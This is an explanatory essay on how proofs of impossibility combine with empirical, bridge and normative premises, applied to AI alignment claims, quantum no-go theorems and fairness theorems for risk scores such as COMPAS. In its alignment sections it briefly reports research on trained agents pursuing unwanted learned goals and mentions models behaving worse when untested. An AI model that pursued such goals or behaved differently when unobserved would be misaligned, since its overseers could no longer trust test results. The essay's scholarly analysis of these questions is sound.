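# Formal proofs with empirical premises in arguments about the limits of AI alignment

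## How a theorem becomes a claim about real AI systems

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems act according to human intentions or values. A babysitter told to get the children to bed by eight might do it by frightening them, which follows the instruction but isn't what the parents intended. Developers want AI systems to avoid this kind of mistake, even in situations no developer foresaw.

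Some researchers argue that nobody can solve AI alignment in general, or that nobody could check a solution, and many of them rely on a mathematical proof. Usually the proof is of an impossibility theorem, which establishes that a stated set of conditions cannot all hold together. These theorems are about formal objects such as functions, programs and sets of inputs, but the conclusion is about products that companies train and sell. To connect the two, an author has to add claims that the proof does not contain, for instance about what training tends to produce or how much safety is enough. The result is a hybrid argument, which draws a conclusion about the world from a proved theorem and unproved premises. It may be a good argument, but the proof establishes only the theorem, and readers (sometimes authors too) easily treat the whole argument as proved.

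### Valid arguments and sound ones

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Suppose someone argues that all toasters are time-travel devices because all toasters are golden and all golden things are time-travel devices. The argument is valid, but it is unsound because its premises are false.

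An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. Finding a false premise in an argument that alignment is impossible removes one reason to believe the conclusion, but it does not show that alignment is possible.

A mathematical proof guarantees that if a theorem's assumptions hold, its conclusion follows. Pythagoras's theorem assumes a right-angled triangle in a flat plane. A triangle drawn on a globe from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way round, and back up to the Pole has three right angles and three equal sides, so the squares on two of the sides do not add up to the square on the third. This does not refute the theorem, because the triangle is not in a flat plane. Some philosophers go further. Deductivism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductivism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* describes, is the view that "2 + 2 = 4" simply means that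 the sentence follows from the axioms of arithmetic. One can reject that account of what numbers are and still accept that theorems depend on their assumptions. When a computer checks every line of a proof, it removes doubt about whether the result follows from the assumptions, but not about whether anything in the world satisfies them.

### Four kinds of premise

The claims in a hybrid argument differ in what it takes to establish them. A mathematical assumption is a condition inside the theorem, like the flatness of the plane. Mathematicians may assume whatever they like and need only work out what follows.

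A bridge premise is the claim that a formal object in the proof stands for the real thing the conclusion is about. Einstein's *Geometry and Experience* (1921) explains why a proof needs one. In the axiom that exactly one straight line passes through any two points, he argued, modern geometry treats "point" and "straight line" as empty terms whose only content comes from the axioms. The theorems are therefore certain, but they do not describe actual objects. To learn anything about measuring rods, one must add the proposition that solid bodies can be arranged relative to one another as bodies are in Euclidean geometry. This addition makes geometry a branch of physics, and only experience can decide whether it is correct. Einstein wrote that this view of geometry made general relativity possible.

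He also faced the objection that no perfectly rigid body exists, so theorems about rigid bodies apply to nothing. He answered that physicists can determine the state of a measuring rod precisely enough for it to stand in for the ideal one. So a bridge premise can be good enough without being exact, but someone has to show that it is good enough.

In AI that work is harder, because there is no standard way to measure properties like alignment. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) treats alignment as a score between 0 and 1 that a single system must reach. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines it as a property of a group in which every member gains at least as much from working together as it would if some members acted selfishly. These are different properties, though both papers call them alignment. A theorem about either may well be relevant to the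 babysitter's kind of failure, but that further claim needs its own defence.

An empirical premise is a claim about real systems or data that observation could support or undermine, such as "Language models behave worse when they believe nobody is testing them." A normative premise is a claim about what ought to be required. Most people think it reasonable to board an aircraft without a proof that it cannot crash. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe safety in much stricter terms, as a search for worst-case guarantees, modelled as a game against an ideal adversary. Their standard may be the right one for very powerful AI, but no theorem or experiment could establish that by itself.

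### Some terms from machine learning

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They choose a measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts the system's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until the system scores well on examples. Generalization is how the trained model behaves on inputs outside its training. For example, a learner who has only driven in dry weather has to generalize when driving in snow.

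Often, many models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently on other inputs. This is called underspecification. For example, two children might get full marks on the multiplication tables up to twelve, one because she has learned to multiply and the other because he has memorised the tables. No question from those tables will distinguish them, though 13 × 14 probably would.

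Even when many models fit the training data, training produces a particular one. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, nearly everyone answers 8, although infinitely many rules fit the three numbers. Learning methods also tend to prefer some solutions among those that fit, and this tendency is called an inductive bias. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute the choice between two equally well-fitting models to inductive biases and random effects, such as the parameters' starting values.

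The term mesa-objective comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). If a trained model searches among possible plans and chooses those that score best by some internal standard, that standard is its mesa-objective. It may differ from the measure on which developers trained the model. Hubinger and colleagues offer human evolution only as an analogy: evolution roughly selected people for passing on their genes, yet people have goals of their own and some decide not to have children. They also point out that a trained model need not have a mesa-objective. Many models may be like their example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but pursues no goal, since the designer did the searching among possible caps.

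### A short argument, taken apart

Versions of the following argument are common. No finite set of tests can determine how a system behaves on all inputs. Trained models pursue unwanted goals where the tests leave their behavior open. Therefore, testing cannot make AI safe.

As it stands this is not valid. The word "safe" appears in the conclusion and in neither premise, and nothing connects an unwanted goal to any harm. A version with the gaps filled might run like this:

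1. For any finite set of tests, there are two possible systems that give the same answers on every test, although one is aligned and the other is not. (A theorem, given its mathematical assumptions.)
2. Real trained models are among these possible systems, and "aligned" in the theorem means what people mean by a safe system. (Bridge premise.)
3. However many tests developers add, most of the trained models that pass have unwanted goals that lead to serious harm in use. (Empirical premise.)
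4. Testing makes AI safe only if most of the models that pass do no serious harm in use. (Normative premise.)
5. Therefore testing cannot make AI safe. (Conclusion.)

This argument is valid, but the conclusion follows from lines 3 and 4 alone, without lines 1 and 2. The theorem guarantees only that line 3 could be true, because if a finite set of tests did determine all behaviour, no harmful model could pass them. Only observation can show whether harmful models do pass, and how often.

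An author could instead tighten the normative premise, so that testing makes AI safe only if it separates every aligned system from every misaligned one. The conclusion then follows from this premise, the theorem and the bridge premise, without the claim about unwanted goals. But it now means only that tests give no perfect guarantee, which few developers would dispute. Because both versions of the argument state their conclusion in the same words, it is easy to prove the weaker version and then present the result as the more alarming one.

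Agarwal's theorem in line 1 is that a checking procedure that finishes in a practical amount of time and never passes a misaligned system must reject some aligned ones. Such a procedure can examine only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems that give the same answers on all of them but differ in their alignment. The procedure must give both systems the same verdict, so if it rejects the misaligned one, it also rejects the aligned one. The assumption about paired systems supplies nearly all of the theorem's content. Agarwal defends it by arguing that an alignment certified by finitely many observations would be mere test-passing, which "defeats the purpose of a guarantee". That is reasonable, but it makes the proof rely on a normative premise about what a guarantee should provide.

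Agarwal's own toy example shows how little such a theorem can imply in a particular case. In it, tiny programs each read a number between 0 and 1 and answer "1" if the number exceeds the program's threshold. A program counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Programs with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on numbers between those values, so a tester who never asks about that range cannot tell them apart. But a tester who knows the 0.05 cutoff can ask about that number, which sorts every program correctly except one whose threshold is exactly 0.05. The theorem still holds because that program is aligned but gets the wrong verdict. Agarwal also derives a larger minimum error, but that result requires an adversary to place the cutoff in a gap between the tester's questions.

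As for line 3, Shah and colleagues showed that training can produce an unwanted goal even when the feedback is correct. A simulated agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway, despite repeated penalties. In another experiment, longer training episodes exposed the agent to more varied situations, and the unwanted goal disappeared. Results like these show that training sometimes produces unwanted goals, but they don't establish the "most" or "however many tests" that line 3 requires.

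### Who argues this way

The survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy collects more than forty impossibility results and conjectures of the kind such arguments draw on, some of them from logic, economics and control theory, and sorts them by mechanism. Deduction covers limits on what proof or computation can settle. Indistinguishability covers cases where different causes produce the same data. Induction covers the problems of choosing among the many models that fit a finite experience. The tradeoffs category covers desirable properties that exclude one another, and intractability covers problems whose solutions would take too much time or memory.

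The survey's main table also records how well established each entry is. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark several entries as unproven and others as holding "under strict assumptions" or "under degenerate conditions", and they list their own three new theorems as proof sketches. They report that some theorems are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit their application.

The survey includes Yampolskiy's earlier result that humanity cannot safely control an intelligence superior to its own. According to the survey, the proof relies on self-referential paradoxes and concerns explicit control, in which the agent takes every order literally. The same proof rules out explicit control over any sufficiently complex agent, including other humans and even oneself. People still manage to employ one another, so the inference from this formal notion of control to the everyday one looks weak. The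 survey concludes more generally that deductive limits rule out 100% guarantees of safety but that probabilistic guarantees remain attainable.

Newer papers vary considerably in how strong their claims are. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) opens with a section whose title includes "A Proof of Logical Impossibility", then presents five "pillars of impossibility". *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) focuses on the limits of checking. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls his theorem a conditional impossibility result and adds that behavioural tests remain informative. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, presents explicit algorithms for reaching alignment alongside his barriers.

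Großmann's hybrid argument in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) combines worst-case theorems, which concern the hardest members of a class, with experiments in which current models misbehave. He concludes that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use, though he grants that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. He answers the objection that approximate alignment might be good enough by saying that even very rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. The arithmetic is right, since one failure per million uses makes a thousand failures in a billion. How much that matters depends on the actual failure rate and on what the failures do, which the theorems don't establish.

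In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) is unusually careful to separate what his theorem proves from what else must be true for the conclusion to follow, a distinction that applies to every hybrid argument. He proves that no rulebook with machine-checkable entries can cover every safe program without also covering an unsafe one. He lists claims he is not making, including that deployed agents fail, and he gives no probability of harm. He also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to defeat the checker, and found the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical".

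## Why an impossibility proof does not say which assumption is false

A school wants to give each of its 200 pupils a music lesson every week. It has one music room with 30 seats and six music periods a week, which makes 180 places, so the plan is impossible. But the arithmetic doesn't show which part of the plan to change. The school could find a second room, add a period or let some pupils miss a week. It could also hold a lesson outdoors, because the calculation relied on the unstated assumption that lessons happen in the music room.

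Impossibility theorems leave the same kind of choice. Physicists call them no-go theorems, and *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines one as a formal argument that a set of physically motivated assumptions conflicts with certain predictions of a theory, so that at least one assumption must be rejected. Deciding which assumption to reject takes evidence and judgement beyond the proof. In two well-known cases, physicists drew conclusions that their theorems did not support.

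### Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables

For many measurements, quantum mechanics predicts only the probabilities of the possible results. If one radium atom decays today and an identical one decays in a hundred years, the theory gives no reason for the difference. Some physicists suspected that such atoms differ in ways the theory leaves out. These differences, called hidden variables, would determine every result, and atoms would seem random only because nobody knew the variables' values.

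In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to exclude hidden variables. One of his assumptions, additivity, is that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. For example, if households spend an average of £900 on rent and £400 on food, they spend an average of £1,300 on the two together, because one can add up each household's bills. But in quantum mechanics, nobody can measure certain pairs of quantities at the same time, so there are no two results to add.

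Spin, which experimenters measure with a magnet set at a chosen angle, is an example. In convenient units, an electron's spin along any direction comes out as +1 or −1. Measuring horizontal spin, vertical spin and their sum requires three different magnet angles, and the possible results for the sum are about +1.41 and −1.41 (the square root of 2). Suppose some electrons are certain to give +1 for horizontal spin and equally likely to give +1 or −1 for vertical spin, so the averages are 1 and 0. Quantum mechanics predicts that the sum will be +1.41 about 85% of the time and −1.41 about 15% of the time, which averages 1. The averages add up, but the individual results cannot, because two values that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2.

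With hidden variables, each particle would have one definite result for every measurement, so the average among particles with the same hidden variables would be that result. If additivity held for these particles too, 1.41 or −1.41 would have to equal 2, 0 or −2. So no hidden variables can satisfy additivity. Von Neumann's derivation was longer and more general. He concluded that for a non-statistical description to be possible, "the present system of quantum mechanics would have to be objectively false."

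Grete Hermann, a philosopher with a doctorate in mathematics, objected to von Neumann's proof in 1935. Quantum mechanics guarantees additivity for a collection of particles in the same quantum state. Hermann argued that nothing guarantees it for a smaller group selected by some further feature, and hidden variables would be such features. In her view, by assuming additivity for the smaller groups, von Neumann had assumed what he set out to prove. According to *Grete Hermann's ethical philosophy of physics* (Reichenberger, 2024), she later wrote that she was willing to drop the charge of circularity. Her main point was that von Neumann had drawn his conclusion too hastily.

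The physicist John Bell made the same criticism in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (1966), without knowing of Hermann's, and supplied a counterexample. In his model, each particle has a hidden number between −½ and ½ which, together with the quantum state, determines the result of every spin measurement. Averaging the results over all values of the number gives exactly the quantum predictions. Additivity holds for these averages but fails for the results at any given value of the number, and only the averages have to agree with quantum mechanics. Bell only needed to show that the proof had not ruled out such a number, and he did not suggest that real particles have one.

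Bell also examined a stronger argument, based on a theorem by Andrew Gleason, which assumes additivity only for quantities that experimenters can measure together. The argument excludes hidden variables for all but the simplest quantum systems. But Bell found that it also relies on an unstated assumption, and he thought the danger lay there rather than in the stated ones. The unstated assumption is that the result of a measurement doesn't depend on what else the experimenter measures at the same time.

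The philosopher Jeffrey Bub defends the proof in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (2010). He reads additivity as von Neumann's definition of "the sum" of two quantities that nobody can measure together, so it can't be false. A hidden-variable theory must then violate a different assumption, that the mathematical objects of quantum mechanics represent properties particles have before anyone measures them. The physicist David Bohm's 1952 theory does violate it. In that theory, a particle in a closed box can be at rest, yet measuring its momentum gives a nonzero result because the measurement changes how the particle moves. Bub therefore concludes from the proof that in any deterministic theory that matches quantum mechanics, measurements cannot always reveal properties that were already there.

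Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, agrees with Bub and adds that von Neumann admitted quantum mechanics might turn out to be false. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reject this defence. They point out that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines the sum, so additivity can be a separate claim, and a false one. Both sides accept the mathematics, and neither thinks the proof excludes every hidden-variable theory. More than eighty years after the proof, they still disagreed about which assumption such a theory must break.

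Historians also disagree about how much harm the proof did. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, writes that for thirty years physicists took it to show that hidden variables were impossible, and that it stopped a research programme. Dieks thinks the usual story is exaggerated, since several physicists saw the proof's limits early on. But he reports that Louis de Broglie, who had proposed a hidden-variable theory in the 1920s, later admitted he had overestimated how general the theorem was.

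### The Coleman–Mandula theorem

A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics the same. Some symmetries concern space and time. Moving a laboratory across town or turning it to face north does not affect how an experiment works. Other symmetries, called internal symmetries, exchange one kind of particle for another. For example, the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, acts almost identically on protons and neutrons.

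In the 1960s physicists hoped to merge the two sorts of symmetry into a single structure. According to Dardashti, they wanted this because a merger might explain why protons and neutrons differ slightly in mass, and would bring particles with different amounts of spin into one family. But in 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under five conditions, the two sorts can only exist side by side without affecting each other. One condition was that there are finitely many types of particle below any given mass. Coleman and Mandula called another "both technical and ugly" and hoped that someone would weaken or remove it. Most of the discussion stopped after their proof.

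Between 1971 and 1974, three groups of physicists merged the symmetries despite the theorem. None had set out to do so, and none mentioned the theorem when they first published. The theorem did not rule out their work because they had dropped an assumption that was not among the five conditions. Coleman and Mandula had represented symmetries with Lie algebras, the standard mathematics for changes that come in arbitrarily small steps, such as rotations. In a Lie algebra, the difference AB − BA measures how much the order of two changes matters. A graded Lie algebra also has elements that combine through the sum AB + BA. These extra elements allow a kind of symmetry, called supersymmetry, that can turn a particle of one spin into a particle of another.

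The theorem is still correct for Lie algebras, and whether nature is supersymmetric is a separate question. But anyone who checked only the five listed conditions would have missed that the theorem doesn't cover graded Lie algebras, even though mathematicians had been writing about them since the mid-1950s.

### What one could give up instead

Dardashti uses this history to distinguish five elements of a no-go theorem. The first is the goal, such as finding a hidden-variable theory. The second is the framework in which the proof is carried out, which may be pure mathematics, an established physical theory or a simplified model. Within that framework, the proof relies on physical assumptions and on the mathematical structures chosen to represent them. Sometimes there are also background assumptions, which the derivation doesn't use but its result contradicts. For instance, a theorem may allow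 only hidden-variable theories that contradict confirmed predictions of quantum mechanics.

People most often respond to the conflict by giving up the goal, which ends the research programme. This is tempting because only the goal has yet to be achieved, while the other elements look like established physics. Someone who rejects a physical assumption instead has to look for a theory without it, though it may be enough to split the assumption into parts and drop one. Background assumptions are usually harder to reject because they tend to have more evidence.

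We can ask whether an impossibility result proved in one framework still holds in another, though it makes little sense to call a framework false. Coleman and Mandula's theorem is about the S-matrix, which relates the particles that enter a collision to those that leave it. The S-matrix can have symmetries that are missing from the equations physicists use to derive it.

The remaining option is to change the mathematics, as supersymmetry did. Dardashti thinks researchers neglect this option. Experiments can support the conservation of energy, but they rarely show that only one mathematical representation is suitable, and nobody has a complete list of alternatives. He therefore recommends treating no-go theorems, at first, as "go theorems" that suggest where to look next. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) makes a similar case about a theorem in quantum field theory.

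This is good advice for a new theorem whose assumptions few people have examined. It is weaker when the elements other than the goal are as well supported as the conservation of energy, or when every attempt to replace them has failed. In those cases the goal is probably the element to give up, and Dardashti accepts that failed replacements strengthen the case for impossibility.

Agarwal's theorem shows that a practical check that never passes a misaligned AI system must reject some aligned ones. This leaves a similar choice. Someone might conclude that checking is hopeless, or accept the loss of some aligned systems, much as a food inspector destroys a whole batch on suspicion. The theorem is compatible with both responses, and the choice between them depends on how many aligned systems the check would reject and how much would be lost by rejecting them.

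### Assumptions chosen for convenience

Coleman and Mandula seem not to have noticed how much their choice of mathematics excluded. Economists often make an assumption they know is false because the mathematics would otherwise be too hard. This causes problems when people forget the reason for the assumption.

In *Chameleons: The Misuse of Theoretical Models in Finance and Economics* (2014), the finance professor Paul Pfleiderer calls some of these models chameleons. A chameleon rests on assumptions with a doubtful connection to the real world, yet people use its conclusions to give advice about the real economy. When critics question the assumptions, defenders reply that the model is only a theoretical exercise. One of Pfleiderer's examples is Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz's paper *Why High Leverage Is Optimal for Banks*, where high leverage means funding a bank mostly with borrowed money.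 Their model leaves out taxes, deposit insurance and conflicts of interest. The last two are among the reasons regulators worry about bank debt, so the result is a poor guide to how much real banks should borrow. Pfleiderer also warns that an author who wants a particular conclusion can usually find assumptions that imply it.

In *The Vanity of Rigour in Economics* (1999), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that the demand for rigour can make economists' conclusions depend on the details of an imaginary economy. Economists have few general principles, she argues, so they must add many such details to deduce anything. She discusses a model by Christopher Pissarides in which unemployed people lose skills and employers respond by creating fewer jobs, so a brief slump has lasting effects. Workers in the model live for exactly two periods. The derivation proves that skill loss prolongs slumps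 in that economy, but leaves open whether it does so in one where people work for forty years.

Defenders of such models can reply that all theories simplify, and that a false assumption may help to isolate a real mechanism. Galileo studied falling bodies by rolling balls down smooth slopes. He could ignore friction because gravity pulls on a ball in the same way whether or not friction is slowing it. Cartwright accepts this kind of idealization, which works when the false assumption removes a disturbance that wouldn't change how the mechanism operates. If the assumption instead supplies something that the conclusion needs, the model hasn't isolated a mechanism.

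It is often hard to tell which of these an assumption does without changing it and deriving the result again. If skill loss still prolongs slumps when workers live for fifty periods, the assumption that they live for two was harmless. Von Neumann's result partly holds when its additivity assumption is weakened. As *Indeterminism and Undecidability* (2020) explains, the Kochen–Specker theorem of the 1960s needs additivity only for quantities that experimenters can measure together, and physicists generally take the theorem to exclude hidden variables whose values are independent of what else the experimenter measures. Coleman and Mandula's restriction does not hold for graded Lie algebras.

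## Fairness theorems, whose empirical premises can be checked

Von Neumann's additivity assumption concerned groups of particles with the same hidden variables, and no experimenter could pick out such groups. The impossibility theorems about fair prediction rely on more ordinary claims, for example that people in one group reoffend more often than people in another. Researchers can check this against records, although the records may be misleading.

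### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years, treating scores above 4 as high risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had high-risk scores. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had low-risk scores. The journalists concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

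Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant much the same thing for both groups. About six in ten defendants who received one went on to reoffend, whether they were black or white. Both sides' figures were correct. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, then proved separately that no imperfect tool can pass both kinds of test if the two groups reoffend at different rates.

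### The identity behind the dispute

ProPublica compared two error rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags as high risk. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it fails to flag. Northpointe compared the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who reoffend. The base rate, p, is the share of the whole group who reoffend.

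These four numbers are not independent. Correctly flagged people make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and wrongly flagged people make up a share (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged people for every correctly flagged one. So

(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

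Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in every group. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 350 of them. Those 350 must be 70% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 150 people who don't reoffend, which is 30% of the 500 such people. The same calculation for lower base rates gives lower false positive rates:

| Base rate | Reoffend | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Don't reoffend | FPR |
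|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 500 | 350 | 150 | 500 | 30% |
| 0.35 | 350 | 245 | 105 | 650 | 16.2% |
| 0.30 | 300 | 210 | 90 | 700 | 12.9% |

The derivation never mentions how the tool works, so it applies equally to a judge's guesses.

In the Broward County data, which covered 6,150 black and white defendants, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With similar PPVs, the error rates had to differ. One could equalise the FPRs by letting the FNRs vary. But Chouldechova calculated that if the PPV for black defendants stayed at the white defendants' 59%, this would raise the FNR for black defendants to about 70%, so the tool would miss most of those who reoffend. One could instead set a different cutoff for each group, so that both error rates match but the PPVs differ. If black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, then by the identity,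 their PPV would be about 70%, compared with 59% for white defendants.

### The same conflict for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues studied scores that are probabilities rather than yes-or-no flags, and considered three conditions. Calibration within groups means, for example, that 40% of the people with a score of 0.4 reoffend in each group. The two balance conditions require that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't reoffend do too. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

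The proof is short. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to that group's base rate. Let x be the average score of people who don't reoffend and y the average score of people who do. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups, so each group must satisfy (1 − p)x + py = p. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, this gives

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone who won't reoffend gets a score of 0 and everyone who will gets a score of 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. For example, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions but doesn't help predict who will reoffend.

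Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the proof applies beyond crime, for example to a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women than in men.

### Do the base rates really differ?

The conclusion that no risk tool can be fair needs three further premises: prediction is imperfect, base rates differ, and a fair tool must meet all the criteria. The first is true of COMPAS, since about four in ten of the people it flagged did not reoffend.

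The claim about base rates is harder to assess. The recorded rates differ between the groups, but Chouldechova warns that the records show who was caught rather than who reoffended. In the FBI figures she cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 60% of both groups reoffended, and police caught 85% of the reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 51% and 39%, as in Broward County, even though the true rates were equal. The theorems would still apply to predictions of rearrest, but they would no longer rule out a tool that met every fairness criterion when predicting actual reoffending.

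We cannot tell from the records which of these situations is real. Someone who trusts the records will attribute the difference in base rates to the groups themselves, while someone who thinks the groups behave alike will take it as a measure of how unequally police catch people. Other evidence can help, such as surveys that ask people about crimes they have committed. Until someone gathers it, the bridge premise that rearrest stands for reoffending has little support. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026) makes the related point that comparing error rates requires reliable information about true outcomes, which isn't always available.

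Altering the data to make the base rates equal doesn't solve this problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The groups then appeared to be at parity on traditional measures, but data from audit studies, which test how employers treat comparable applicants, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

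### Does fairness require all the criteria?

This is a normative premise, and some philosophers reject it. In 2021 Brian Hedden argued against it with an example about coins. In a version of his example, everyone carries a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and a program predicts heads whenever the label is above 0.5. In one room, 80 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 20 have coins with a 25% chance. In another room, 20 people have the 75% coins and 80 have the 25% coins. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, the first room has 35 tails, and the program wrongly predicts heads for 20 of them, an FPR of 57%. The second room has 65 tails and five wrong predictions of heads, an FPR of 8%. Yet the program does not seem unfair to anyone, since it treats every coin according to its true chance. Hedden concluded that, of the usual statistical criteria,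 only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness.

One reply is that people don't come labeled with their chance of reoffending. A risk tool estimates that chance from the records of other people who resemble the defendant in a few respects, such as age and previous arrests. Better information might have separated those who reoffend from those who don't, so its absence can burden one group more than another. In the coin example, no better information exists before the toss.

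Another reply concerns consequences. Chouldechova considered a policy under which high-risk defendants receive longer sentences. Among people who don't reoffend, the difference in average sentence between the groups equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the extra time. If a high-risk score added a year, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants who would not. A defender of Hedden's view can answer that the sentencing policy is unfair, not the prediction. That may be right, but a court that uses the tool still has to justify the sentences.

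There are also good reasons for each criterion on its own. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that without calibration within groups, a judge has an incentive to treat defendants with the same score differently depending on their group. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Elzayn and Goldin justify the balance conditions by the principle that people who are alike in the relevant respect deserve to be treated alike. But good reasons for wanting each criterion don't show that a tool must meet all of them to be fair. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that the important criterion depends on the use. Equal FNRs may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal FPRs for a decision to detain someone, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads against a single threshold. If only one criterion matters in each case, the theorems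 create no conflict.

Meeting several criteria may not be enough for fairness either. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a tool can pass every test on a finite list and still fail some further test. The further test may be trivial, because in their framework any difference between the groups' data violates some criterion, even a difference in average age. The theorem doesn't address whether such a difference is unfair.

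### Allowing small differences

The theorems also assume that the criteria must hold exactly. Few people would call a tool unfair because its false positive rates for two groups were 12.9% and 13%. A useful test of any impossibility result is to relax its exact conditions a little and see whether the conclusion still holds. In alignment, for example, Agarwal's theorem is about checks that never pass a misaligned system, and a developer might reasonably ask what changes if a check may pass one in a million such systems.

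In the worked example, two groups with base rates of 0.35 and 0.30 and identical PPVs and FNRs have FPRs 3.3 percentage points apart. If differences of up to five points are acceptable, the tool meets all the criteria. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the FPRs are 17 points apart.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the possible combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV for 121 pairs of base rates. When all three measures had to match exactly between groups, they found 3,640 combinations, all for groups with equal base rates. Allowing differences of up to five points raised the total to 36,796, and ten points raised it to 199,314. With the five-point tolerance, there were 1,116 combinations for base rates of 0.4 and 0.5, but only 257 for base rates of 0.3 and 0.5.

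These are combinations of numbers rather than trained models, and some of them describe poor tools. Suppose a tool misses 90% of reoffenders and has a PPV of 0.7 in both groups. If the groups' base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, its FPRs are 4.3% and 1.8%. Those rates are within five percentage points of each other, but someone who won't reoffend is still more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

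Bell and colleagues recognised this problem and used ratios with real data. Each group's FPR, FNR and PPV had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. The five datasets covered Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese pupils' grades, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh, and American census data, including income and travel time. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of dividing people into groups, a solver looked for a list of people to select that met all three conditions and was right about no more than 70% of them.

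The solver failed to find any such list in only three cases, where the base rates differed by 6.4, 14.9 and 18.4 percentage points. The 6.4-point case was an exam outcome with base rates of 4.3% for female students and 10.7% for male students. The identity depends on p/(1 − p), which was 2.7 times as large for the male students despite the small gap in percentage points. The solver succeeded for travel time by race, where the gap was 20.6 points, as long as it selected no more than about 55% of people.

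Of the cases where the solver succeeded, diabetes looked the hardest, with base rates of 90% for women and 45% for men. The solver found acceptable lists only when selecting 5% to 10% of patients, and even the longest list would include at most about 11% of the people with diabetes. Comparing false negative rates by ratio is a weak test when a tool misses nearly everyone with the disease. For example, rates of 98% and 90% easily pass, although people with the disease are five times as likely to be on the list in one group as in the other.

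The solver also knew everyone's true outcome, which a real tool has to predict. The results therefore show that acceptable selections exist, but Bell and colleagues leave open whether training would find a model that makes them. Their evidence is enough to reject the claim that differing base rates always force large violations, but it gives no estimate of how often a developer could avoid them.

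### Why the approximate theorem allows this

Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a score nearly meets the three conditions, the data must be nearly a case of equal base rates or perfect prediction. At first this seems to contradict what Bell and colleagues found, but the answer depends on what "nearly" means. For a relative error of ε in the conditions, the proof gives a bound of

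f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

Either the base rates are within f(ε) of each other, or the average score of people who reoffend is at least 1 − f(ε) in each group. The bound grows much faster than the error:

| Error allowed in the conditions | Base rates within | Or average score of reoffenders at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 points | 0.97 |
| 1% | 11 points | 0.89 |
| 5% | 32 points | 0.68 |
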